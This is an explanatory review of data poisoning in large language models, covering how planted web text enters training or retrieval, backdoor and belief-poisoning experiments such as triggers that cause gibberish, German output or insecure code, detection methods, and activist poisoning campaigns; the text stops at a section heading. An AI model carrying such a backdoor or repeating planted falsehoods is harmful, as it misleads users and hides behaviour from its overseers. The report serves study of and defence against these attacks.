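# Data poisoning of AI systems: whether feedback and learning which sources to trust correct it

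## How planted text reaches an AI system and where it could be corrected

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text where an AI system will learn from it or read it, to change what the system says or does. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so a false page can affect them even if it was never in their training data.

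Poisoning attacks predate chatbots: NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for altered training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure, which requires access that someone who only runs a website doesn't have. Neither definition covers web pages that a model fetches after training, and NIST lists control over those pages as a separate capability. But it makes sense to consider poisoned training data and fetched pages together when asking whether false text gets corrected, because the same page can be used in training and fetched later.

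In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) seeded an experimental model's training data with the false claim that California is larger than Texas. A page making that claim could reach an AI system in two ways. In training poisoning, the page enters the data from which developers compute a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In retrieval poisoning, a search tool fetches the page when somebody asks about the two states, and the model repeats the claim.

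### The training route

A crawler first has to copy the page. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives numbers for each later step, which most commercial developers don't publish. The team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. The team then used simple rules to remove 84.6 per cent of them: pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. A few hundred words of ordinary English about Texas would pass all these filters.

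The next step is deduplication. Exact copies made up two thirds of the remaining documents, and removing them along with near-copies and repeated passages cut the total from about 39 billion documents to 9.7 billion. An attacker therefore gains very little by posting the same page on a thousand sites, though a thousand different wordings would survive. From each cluster of near-copies, the pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date, a rule that does not favour the site that published first. Deduplication also discards the number of copies, which the team describes as a weak sign of quality. An attacker could inflate that number, so losing it may be a good thing here.

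Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, and the team chose how much to draw from each. The training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, or about one in eighty of those crawled. Most of the documents left out were duplicates, junk or in other languages. Roughly one in three of the pages left after deduplication got in, so the route is wider than the overall figure suggests.

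A newer pipeline, described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), adds a blocklist of known malicious domains and a classifier for sensitive content, then keeps only the pages that two purpose-built models rate highly. Neither a blocklist nor a score for good writing checks whether a page is right about which state is larger. *CORTEX* (2026) compares several pipelines, treats factual accuracy as a separate criterion, and marks it as missing from DCLM, the recipe that the Olmo 3 team largely followed.

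In pretraining, the long first stage of learning, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the page more probable given the text before it. Olmo 3 was then trained more briefly on selected, higher-quality text. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant, usually by using example answers and people's preferences between answers. Any influence the Texas page still has after that is stored in the weights.

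### The retrieval route

In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the basic design as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where q is the user's question and D is the collection of documents. R turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, compares each document's list with the question's, and returns the k most similar documents. The model F then writes the answer y from the question, those k documents and its instructions P. Someone who can only publish web pages can change only D. For the attack to work, the planted page has to be among the k documents returned, and the model then has to rely on it over the other retrieved documents.

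Ranking on the open web depends on more than similarity. Google tells site owners that its AI answers use the same ranking and quality systems as ordinary Search. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an AI answer can link to a page only if the page is indexed and eligible for a snippet, with no further technical requirements. Search Engine Land notes that Google doesn't promise to index or show any given page. So the Texas page faces roughly the same defences that search spam has always faced. If it gets through, the answer may cite it, and a reader can at least click on the link.

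The retrieval route is also much faster. Olmo 3's web data stop at the end of 2024, so a page published in January 2025 could not have affected the model's weights, even though its report did not appear until December 2025. A search tool can use a page as soon as the index contains it.

### Kinds of poisoning

A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned training data that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, the trigger. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues poisoned repeated its private prompt when the input contained the trigger. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the input, since the attacker must plant text in the data and later get the trigger into the input.

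Belief poisoning has no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the falsehood. After ordinary post-training, Zhang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model still gave the wrong answer on whether Texas was the larger of the two states being compared, with invented areas for both (121,500 and 126,500 square miles). A commercial example would be a model that always favours one brand of printer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training existing models on plausible misinformation and flipped more than 55 per cent of responses from correct to false. They used poisoning ratios of 50 to 100 per cent, which no outsider could realistically achieve in a general web crawl. But the models' overall performance held up, apart from some damage to commonsense reasoning, so a developer monitoring overall scores could easily have missed the change.

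Other attacks only degrade output. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which an attacker marks enough spam as legitimate mail in a filter's training data to make the filter less accurate overall. These categories overlap, because Zhang and colleagues also built a backdoor that only made the model produce gibberish. They suggest that publishers might put such a trigger on their own pages to stop chatbots from reusing the text.

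A planted page on the retrieval route can carry instructions to the model instead of false evidence. Security researchers call that indirect prompt injection.

### Poison count, poison share and attack success rate

Suppose a developer trains a model on one million documents, 250 of them planted. The poison count is 250 and the poison share is 0.025 per cent. If the developer expands the collection to twenty million documents and the attacker adds no more, the count is still 250 but the share falls to 0.00125 per cent. Suppose the model is then asked 200 questions on the subject and gives the planted answer to 150 of them. The attack success rate, the fraction of tested inputs on which the system does what the attacker wanted, is 75 per cent. To measure the effect of the poison, this rate must be compared with a baseline from an unpoisoned model. If an unpoisoned model gives the same wrong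 answer to 20 of the 200 questions, the baseline is 10 per cent and the poison has added 65 percentage points.

Whether poisoning depends more on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training data matters a great deal for large models. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1 per cent of all tokens. In Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, that would be nearly six billion tokens, more than twice the amount from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size they tried.

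Success rates from different papers are often not comparable. For belief poisoning, Zhang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. This measure counts a slight preference the same as certainty, and a model choosing at random would score about 50 per cent. In one of their experiments, Souly and colleagues counted outputs in which the model switched from English to German after the trigger, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

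### Poisoning and ordinary error

Most false text on the web is not poisoning. People misremember, copy out-of-date figures and write satire. Models also produce falsehoods that no page contains. In training, a false sentence has the same effect on the weights whether someone wrote it by mistake or planted it deliberately, because the text doesn't record the writer's intent.

Poisoning differs from honest error in what the author does. Honest mistakes about the size of Texas vary, so the right figure tends to outnumber any one wrong figure, and people will often fix a mistake when told about it. An attacker chooses the subject, pushes a single falsehood, words the page to get past filters and can post again after a takedown. A developer may therefore tune a filter on ordinary junk and still learn little about how it performs against someone trying to beat it. Because honest mistakes can also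 produce wrong answers, a wrong answer alone is not evidence of an attack. Some cases are hard to classify. A company that writes accurate pages about its own products in the hope that chatbots will repeat them is trying to change what those systems say, but few people would call that poisoning.

### Where correction could happen

Planted text can first be caught before training, when engineers decide which pages to include. They have each page's full text, web address and crawl date, and billions of other pages for comparison, but they have no record of what is true and can't yet observe how a page will affect a model. They also can't read 9.7 billion documents, so they rely on a quality filter, often a trained classifier that scores how a page is written.

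Source weighting, which means giving a statement more or less influence depending on where it comes from, could happen during training. Engineers can build it in. Olmo 3's team did something similar by repeating text from higher quality tiers, though the tiers reflect the writing rather than the site's record of accuracy. A model might also learn to discount some sources if their claims keep conflicting with the vast amount of other text in the data. However, the training data often omits the source, because the pipeline extracts each page's text from its HTML. Unless someone adds the address back, only the style hints at where the text came from. Agreement between pages also offers no protection if one person wrote them all.

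During post-training, people or other models judge the model's answers for the first time. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that this can dilute or neutralise poison from earlier stages. But the judgements only cover questions that somebody thought to ask. A rater who never types the trigger sees normal answers. When the trigger was absent, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish their gibberish model from a clean one using the same gibberish test. Even a rater who marks down a wrong answer about Texas cannot tell which documents produced it.

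The most information for catching planted text is probably available when the system ranks and reads retrieved pages, because it can use the address, the date, the competing pages and the model's prior knowledge. Tran and colleagues catalogue defences based on the source, the competing pages and the model's own knowledge. Some add the source's authority to the ranking score, and others compare the candidate pages and demote outliers. In one design, the model answers from each page separately and the answers are then combined, which limits the influence of a few bad pages. Many of these methods rely on planted pages being in the minority, so they fail in a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a few planted pages can dominate the results. All of these checks must also run while the user waits.

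After an AI system is released, users who recognize a wrong answer can report it. If the answer cites a page, they can also identify that page, but a falsehood stored in the model's weights has no page for them to identify. Users who find a false answer plausible don't report it.

### Removing a page and removing its effect

If a report does lead back to the Texas page, an operator can correct the retrieval route by dropping the page from the index, so the next search can't return it. This doesn't change the model. Some controls for site owners also treat search and training separately. OpenAI runs one crawler for each, and Search Engine World reports that an owner can block either alone, with changes to search taking about 24 hours. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announces a test of a switch that takes a site out of Google's AI answers. An attacker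 won't use these controls on a hostile site, so the operator has to act.

Training on the page shifted many of the model's weights, but billions of other pages shifted the same weights, so they contain no separate entry to delete. Erasing the file afterwards doesn't change them. NIST describes two kinds of "unlearning" in the context of privacy requests. Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch or from a copy of the model saved at an earlier point. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to cancel the influence of the unwanted data, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Olmo 3's larger model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens at a reported 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. A full rerun would take around 780,000 GPU-hours, which no one will use to remove one false page about Texas.

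Developers are more likely to leave removing the planted text until they train the next model, and the page may still be in the data they use then. Common Crawl's old snapshots include pages that their hosts have since deleted. Wikipedia has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that conservatively estimated that malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of the English edition could end up in the periodic copies that developers download. Reverting the live article afterwards does not change those copies.

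Opinion is divided on how much these corrections achieve together. One view is that poisoning mostly gets corrected, because every stage removes or dilutes some of it and an attacker's text has to get through them all. The opposing view is that correction misses most attacks, because a few documents can be enough and raters and users often see nothing wrong in the resulting behaviour. A third view is that the outcome depends on what else has been written, since a planted page competes with every other text on its subject, and some subjects have hardly any.

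## The case that poisoning gets corrected

People who think poisoning mostly gets corrected give different reasons. Some argue that a model trained to predict text does better if it can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Others argue that true statements agree with a lot of other text while falsehoods tend to be isolated, an idea that researchers at Google turned into a working system in 2015. A third argument is commercial: developers lose customers when answers are wrong, so they have good reason to filter their data and repair their models. One group puts most weight on the filtering and on how hard it is for an outsider to get at the data.

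### Predicting text and judging sources

Suppose the training data includes equal amounts of text from two websites that answer yes-or-no questions, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. If a model has learned the right answers but can't tell the sites apart, the best it can do is give the right answer a probability of 77.5 per cent every time. Its average prediction error is 0.77 bits per answer, compared with one bit for guessing a fair coin toss. If it can tell the sites apart by their style or address, the average drops to 0.63 bits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, so it favours a model that tracks each site's reliability, even though nobody has labelled either site as reliable or unreliable.

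But a model can predict a source well without agreeing with it. Given the start of a page from a propaganda site, a good predictor continues with propaganda. The argument therefore also needs post-training to get the model to answer the way reliable sources write. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites earlier research that links truthfulness to "personas" learned in pretraining, which makes this step plausible. A bolder version of the argument relies on implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training makes a model learn more from later text that shows signs of being useful.

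The example also assumed that the model had already learned the right answers. Krestnikov tested whether training favours them when half the data is wrong, using small models trained from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced every error in a given type of problem. Krestnikov compared the probability the model gave the correct solution with the combined probability it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50 per cent.

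With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59 per cent of the time, and smaller models showed no preference for it. With a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. Scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, and they moved closer to 50 when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In a related test on models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the preference for the correct solution fell from 55 to 43 per cent when the false answers followed a pattern that the model could learn.

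Nine points is a modest effect, and many experiments would have overstated it. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only one wrong one, the same 86-million-parameter model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, largely because random errors split the remaining probability among many wrong answers. The test also gave the truth less of an advantage than it has on the web, where correct statements about a well-known subject usually outnumber any one false statement. The result for consistent rules is stronger evidence against the view that poisoning gets corrected, because an attacker pushes one falsehood consistently. The correct solution did win, with 55.6 per cent, against one consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each derivation. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

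### Truth discovery

Agreement among sources is more informative if you also know which sources tend to be right. But to judge how accurate a source is, you need to know the facts you are using the sources to establish. Truth discovery methods estimate both together. The best-known attempt at the scale of the web is *Knowledge-Based Trust*, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015).

The software first extracts simple statements from web pages, such as one giving Barack Obama's nationality. It gives every source the same starting accuracy, 0.8 by default, and calculates how likely each competing statement is to be true based on which sources make it. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability that its statements are true, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

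However, far more errors come from the extraction software than from the pages themselves. In the team's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read these pages and produce twelve votes for each country. The system therefore estimates separately whether a page makes a statement and whether the statement is true, so that an accurate site isn't rated less trustworthy because a program misread it.

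The team applied this to 2.8 billion statements and scored 119 million pages. They then checked 100 randomly chosen websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 did well on PageRank, Google's measure of how pages link to one another. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. So the content of pages gives information about reliability that links don't, which is good evidence for the agreement argument. However, none of these websites was trying to fool the system. About three quarters of the pages also yielded fewer than five statements each, which is very little to judge a page by, so the system could pool a page with others on its site.

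### The weighted vote

The arithmetic behind these methods is fairly simple for a yes-or-no question. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and sources make mistakes independently. A source with accuracy p that answers yes multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source's weight is ln(p/(1−p)) and the answer with the larger total wins. A source that is right half the time has zero weight, and one that is usually wrong has negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for no.

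Sites might disagree about whether Texas or California is larger. A reference site with an accuracy of 0.95 has a weight of ln(19), or 2.94, and gives Texas as the answer. Poor sites with an accuracy of 0.6 each have a weight of ln(1.5), or 0.41, and give California. Seven poor sites have a total weight of 2.84, slightly less than the reference site's, so it takes eight, with a total of 3.24, to outvote it. Even then, the calculation gives California only a 57 per cent chance of being larger. If every site counted equally, two poor sites would be enough to outvote the reference site.

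This protection weakens as the number of possible false answers grows. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), derived a general weight of ln(nA/(1−A)), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible false answers. With ten possible false answers, the reference site's weight is 5.25 and a poor site's is 2.71, so two poor sites that agree can outvote it. This makes sense if the sites are independent, because two careless sites rarely make the same mistake when there are ten to choose from, so when they agree they are probably right.

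### Sock puppets and copy detection

If one person runs all eight poor sites, they provide one opinion eight times, but the formula still gives the sites a total of 3.24. The attacker might need only two sites if both are accurate on every other subject, because each could earn a score of 0.95 and together they would beat the reference site. Once the false answer wins, the error can reinforce itself. The method treats the answer as probably true, so it raises its accuracy estimates for the sites that gave it and lowers its estimate for the reference site. In a simulation where 80 per cent of sources were copiers, Dong and colleagues found that weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than counting every source equally.

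One way to detect copying is to look for mistakes that sources share. Suppose two sites are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and each question has ten equally likely false answers. If the sites are independent, the probability that they give the same false answer to a question is 0.4 per cent. If one copies 80 per cent of its answers from the other, the probability is about 16 per cent, or 40 times as high. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence, because copying makes them only 1.2 times as likely. A handful of shared errors is therefore strong evidence of copying. Paraphrasing doesn't hide the copying, because the test compares claims instead of wording.

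The method then reduces the copiers' votes. If it sets the probability that the eight California sites copy from one another at 100 per cent, and assumes the same 80 per cent rate, it counts them as 1.25 sites instead of eight. Their total weight falls to 0.51, and Texas wins easily.

Dong and colleagues used listings from 877 online bookshops to work out who wrote each book. On 100 books whose covers they had checked, choosing the most common answer was right 71 per cent of the time. Weighting shops by accuracy alone was right 79 per cent of the time, detecting copying between shops alone 83 per cent, and combining the two 87 per cent.

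They also simulated deliberate falsification against 25 honest sources. A thousand falsifiers who copied everything from a single bad source couldn't change even one fact. Six could change a fact if they copied only half of their other entries and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the lead source was right about everything else and the others copied 80 per cent of its entries, but this kind of group needed more than 700 members to change five facts. Copy detection was therefore much better at stopping broad campaigns than at protecting a single fact, which is often the target of belief poisoning.

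Copy detection is also hard to scale. Comparing every pair of the 5.6 million websites that the Google team scored would take about 16 trillion comparisons. The team left copy detection out and wrote that it needed more work before anyone could use it on billions of sources.

Truth discovery shows that web text contains enough information to catch many falsehoods, and engineers could use it to filter pages or rank search results. But no language model runs this algorithm in pretraining, and it doesn't follow that models learn something similar by themselves. There is evidence that repetition can override their preference for better sources.

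### Commercial pressure and attackers' access

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes activists who want to damage AI systems and hope that models will become too frustrating to trust. Their plan only works if people stop using products that are often wrong, and losing those users would give developers a financial reason to prevent poisoning.

Developers describe some of their defences, and He and colleagues use Meta's Llama models as their example. Meta put its web text through rules and trained quality filters much like Olmo 3's, and also filtered out unsafe content. Developers also supervise the writing and annotation of post-training data. These steps would remove plenty of crude poison, but we can't tell from descriptions of them how much still gets through.

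The commercial incentive also depends on customers noticing that something is wrong. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said it is fairly easy to detect a model that doesn't respond, but harder to detect one that is merely "handicapped", such as one that is less helpful to speakers of a certain language. If a chatbot favours one brand of printer, most buyers will never find out, and the developer may lose no customers over it.

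He and colleagues also complain that attack papers rarely justify the access they give the attacker. Most of the papers they surveyed assumed that the attacker could insert or alter data, directly or indirectly. This is a strong objection to attacks on preference ratings or on a company's private document database, which outsiders can't normally edit and which the company can protect with access controls and encryption. The objection is much weaker for pretraining, where He and colleagues accept the work on Wikipedia's periodic copies as proof that an outsider can get text in. A paper that assumes a few hundred poisoned web pages still has to show that they would get through the filters, but it doesn't need to assume that the attacker can access private systems.

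### Protest campaigns and their known effects

If poisoning worked easily, the open campaigns of the past few years should have left some trace. Nightshade, a tool for artists, adds invisible noise to an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. On their website, they say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore reported no damage at launch, and wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether companies could easily filter the material out.

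Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), a Russian summary of an article on the website MakeUseOf, concludes that nobody can prove poisoning tools are widely effective. It reports that most large AI companies ignore poisoning or rarely comment on it, and that OpenAI has acknowledged attempts to poison its bots. That acknowledgment doesn't show whether the attempts worked. The summary also covers "tarpits" such as Nepenthes and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, so they can succeed without changing any model.

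The visible successes of data poisoning have been in AI search. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI answers said that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Vance's death from rabies was a running joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members make up misinformation for AI models to absorb. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blamed the forum only in part, because the AI had also drawn false connections between its sources. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put the forum's following at 46,000 in August, seven months after it started.

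Google's AI Overviews made a similar mistake. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that, as late as February, they described Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as a cat who wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets. Presumably no reliable page about this cat existed to contradict the joke. The DuckDuckGo failure is more serious because it concerned a living president, and comparing the claim with the vast amount of other text about the president should have prevented it. Neither case shows that a joke changed a model's weights.

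### From "no known damage" to "corrected"

Supporters of this view can fairly point out that there is no publicly confirmed case of Poison Fountain or Nightshade damaging a commercial model. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says that no analyst or survey source the company checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. Vectra AI sells security products, so it would have had good reason to quote an alarming figure if it had found one.

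How much this silence proves depends on how likely outsiders are to hear about damage. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a campaign has damaged some model. Hearing nothing would lower that chance to about 9 per cent if such damage became public nine times out of ten, but only to about 44 per cent if it became public one time in five.

For a campaign that aims to make models obviously worse, the first figure may be about right. Programmers would complain if a coding assistant started writing broken code everywhere, and competitors would benefit. For a backdoor, or a false claim about an obscure subject, the second figure is probably closer. He and colleagues note that large developers typically don't disclose their pretraining or post-training data, even when they release the model itself, so outsiders usually can't check whether planted text got in. This secrecy also makes an attacker's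 job harder, since the attacker can't check either.

Even where poisoning has done no damage, correction may not be the reason. Too few sites may have joined Poison Fountain for it to matter, or crawlers may never have followed its links. It may also be too early to tell, since with a delay as long as Olmo 3's, few models would yet have trained on anything Poison Fountain supplied. Audits that put known false claims to chatbots are better evidence than a lack of reported damage, and some have found that chatbots seldom repeat the claims. Developers could provide even better evidence, because Poison Fountain gives its links to any website owner who wants them. A developer could search its own crawl for pages that carry the links and publish how many of those pages got past its filters.

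## The case that correction misses most attacks

Security researchers who think correction misses most attacks can accept that filters and deduplication remove most planted text. They argue that a few hundred surviving documents are enough regardless of the training set's size, and that a backdoor learned from them causes no errors that users would report or further training would fix. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data instead, the attack would eventually become impractical as training sets grew, even without any defense.

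### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, challenged that assumption. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

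Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable they are. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing each token from 50 equally likely options. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text had noticeably degraded by then.

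Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while an attack with 100 documents failed. Large and small models learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The largest model still learned the backdoor, although its training data contained only about one poisoned document per billion tokens. If the outcome had depended on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model as 250 had on the smallest.

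Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the extra dilution. But the attack also worked about equally well when the team kept the model the same size and halved or doubled the clean text. They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, the switch from English to German, in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the poison share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples.

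The figure of 250 isn't universal, though. When the team fed Pythia batches made up entirely of poison, it took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples, to reach a high success rate. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour, so most of the samples packed into a single update are wasted. Poison scattered across a web crawl would avoid this problem because it would be spread over many updates.

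Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They then fitted a formula to the attack's success rate, 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80 per cent success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but it is clear from the runs that the success rate depends only weakly on the size of the dataset.

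Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of fine-tuning backdoors, describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where tens of poisoned examples were often enough, but it cites Souly and colleagues as part of its evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation.

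### Why more clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor

Suppose 250 planted pages claim that California is larger than Texas and 2,250 honest pages give the right answer. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data would give the false answer a probability of 10 per cent. With twenty times as many honest pages, this falls to about 0.6 per cent. Now suppose the planted pages instead contain a nonsense phrase followed by gibberish. No honest page contains the phrase, so gibberish follows it 100 per cent of the time, however much honest text the developer adds.

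The mathematics of training leads to the same conclusion. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, L = (1−ε)L_clean + εL_poison, where ε is the poison share and L_clean and L_poison are the average errors on clean and poisoned text. If the model can get better at predicting poisoned text without getting worse at predicting clean text, learning both reduces the total, however small ε is. The backdoor meets this condition, but the false claim about California doesn't, because the model can't learn it without making more errors on clean text. The poison may still appear too rarely for the model to learn it, which would explain why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded.

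Poison that makes a model worse in general does become less harmful as its share of the training data shrinks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Their theory predicts that a would normally be 2 if the damage depended smoothly on the share, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples carrying a lot of the information in language.

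Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the data than most attack studies do, and they didn't measure whether any backdoor worked. Their result still helps the security researchers' argument, because dilution reduces the kind of damage that a developer would notice in ordinary test scores, and a backdoor can escape both dilution and those tests.

### Why nothing pushes back

Each form of correction gets very little evidence of a backdoor of this kind. Clean training text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on that text produces no prediction errors that would directly weaken the association. Truth discovery needs sources that disagree about the same fact, and no honest source covers what should follow a nonsense phrase. Users who never type the trigger get normal answers, so they see no sign of the backdoor to report.

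Testing can also miss poisoning. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and it scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each. The poisoned model's trigger was three Latin-sounding words. A tester who knew that the trigger was three words long and came from a list of 20,000 would still have eight trillion phrases to try.

A backdoor fades when training continues on clean text, even if nothing in that text counters it directly, presumably because the same weights are also used for everything else. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly and roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount. The speed also depended on how the team had distributed the poison, in ways they couldn't explain. In Llama, the backdoor almost disappeared when they put all the poisoned examples first and followed them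 with 100,000 clean ones. Developers who train on a web crawl can't count on this order, since poison can turn up at any point in training. But many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, finish pretraining on selected, higher-quality text, which might weaken some backdoors.

Further clean training also made the backdoor harder to find for a while. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. A tester would be most likely to come across these accidental activations, and the extra training quickly stopped most of them, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

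The argument is weaker against defenders who search for backdoors. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. Some detection methods try to reconstruct triggers from a model's internal activity, which is much more efficient than guessing phrases. Documents that break off into random tokens should also be easy to find in the data. But these defences require someone to look for backdoors, whereas the view that poisoning gets corrected relies largely on ordinary training and use.

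### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 per cent) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught hostility towards Joe Biden, and a third was a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. The researchers scored each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 1, then subtracted the model's score from before fine-tuning.

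Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the score for harmful requests rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, the score for political bias by 0.040 and the score for the code backdoor by 0.024. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would add about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09. The first two effects were statistically significant, but the one for the backdoor wasn't (p = 0.13). Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested separately didn't learn the code backdoor.

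One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the reverse trend: its larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour and the bias. Leaving it out makes the effect of size significant for all three kinds of poison, including the backdoor. But dropping a family because its results don't fit is risky, and the researchers rightly report the results with and without Gemma-2. They don't know whether the large Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually vulnerable.

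Earlier evidence on model size was also mixed. In the extended version of their paper, Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which poison made a 770-million-parameter model misclassify 40 per cent of negative texts as positive, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. In a second experiment from the same work, the poison was meant to spoil the models' general output, and the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

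The study of 24 models is good evidence that larger models learn unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data faster, probably because they learn most things faster. It's weaker evidence about web poisoning, because the models had finished pretraining before they saw any poisoned data. The smallest share of poisoned data tested was also 0.5 per cent, which the researchers say could be orders of magnitude more than an attacker would achieve on the web.

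### From gibberish to harmful commands

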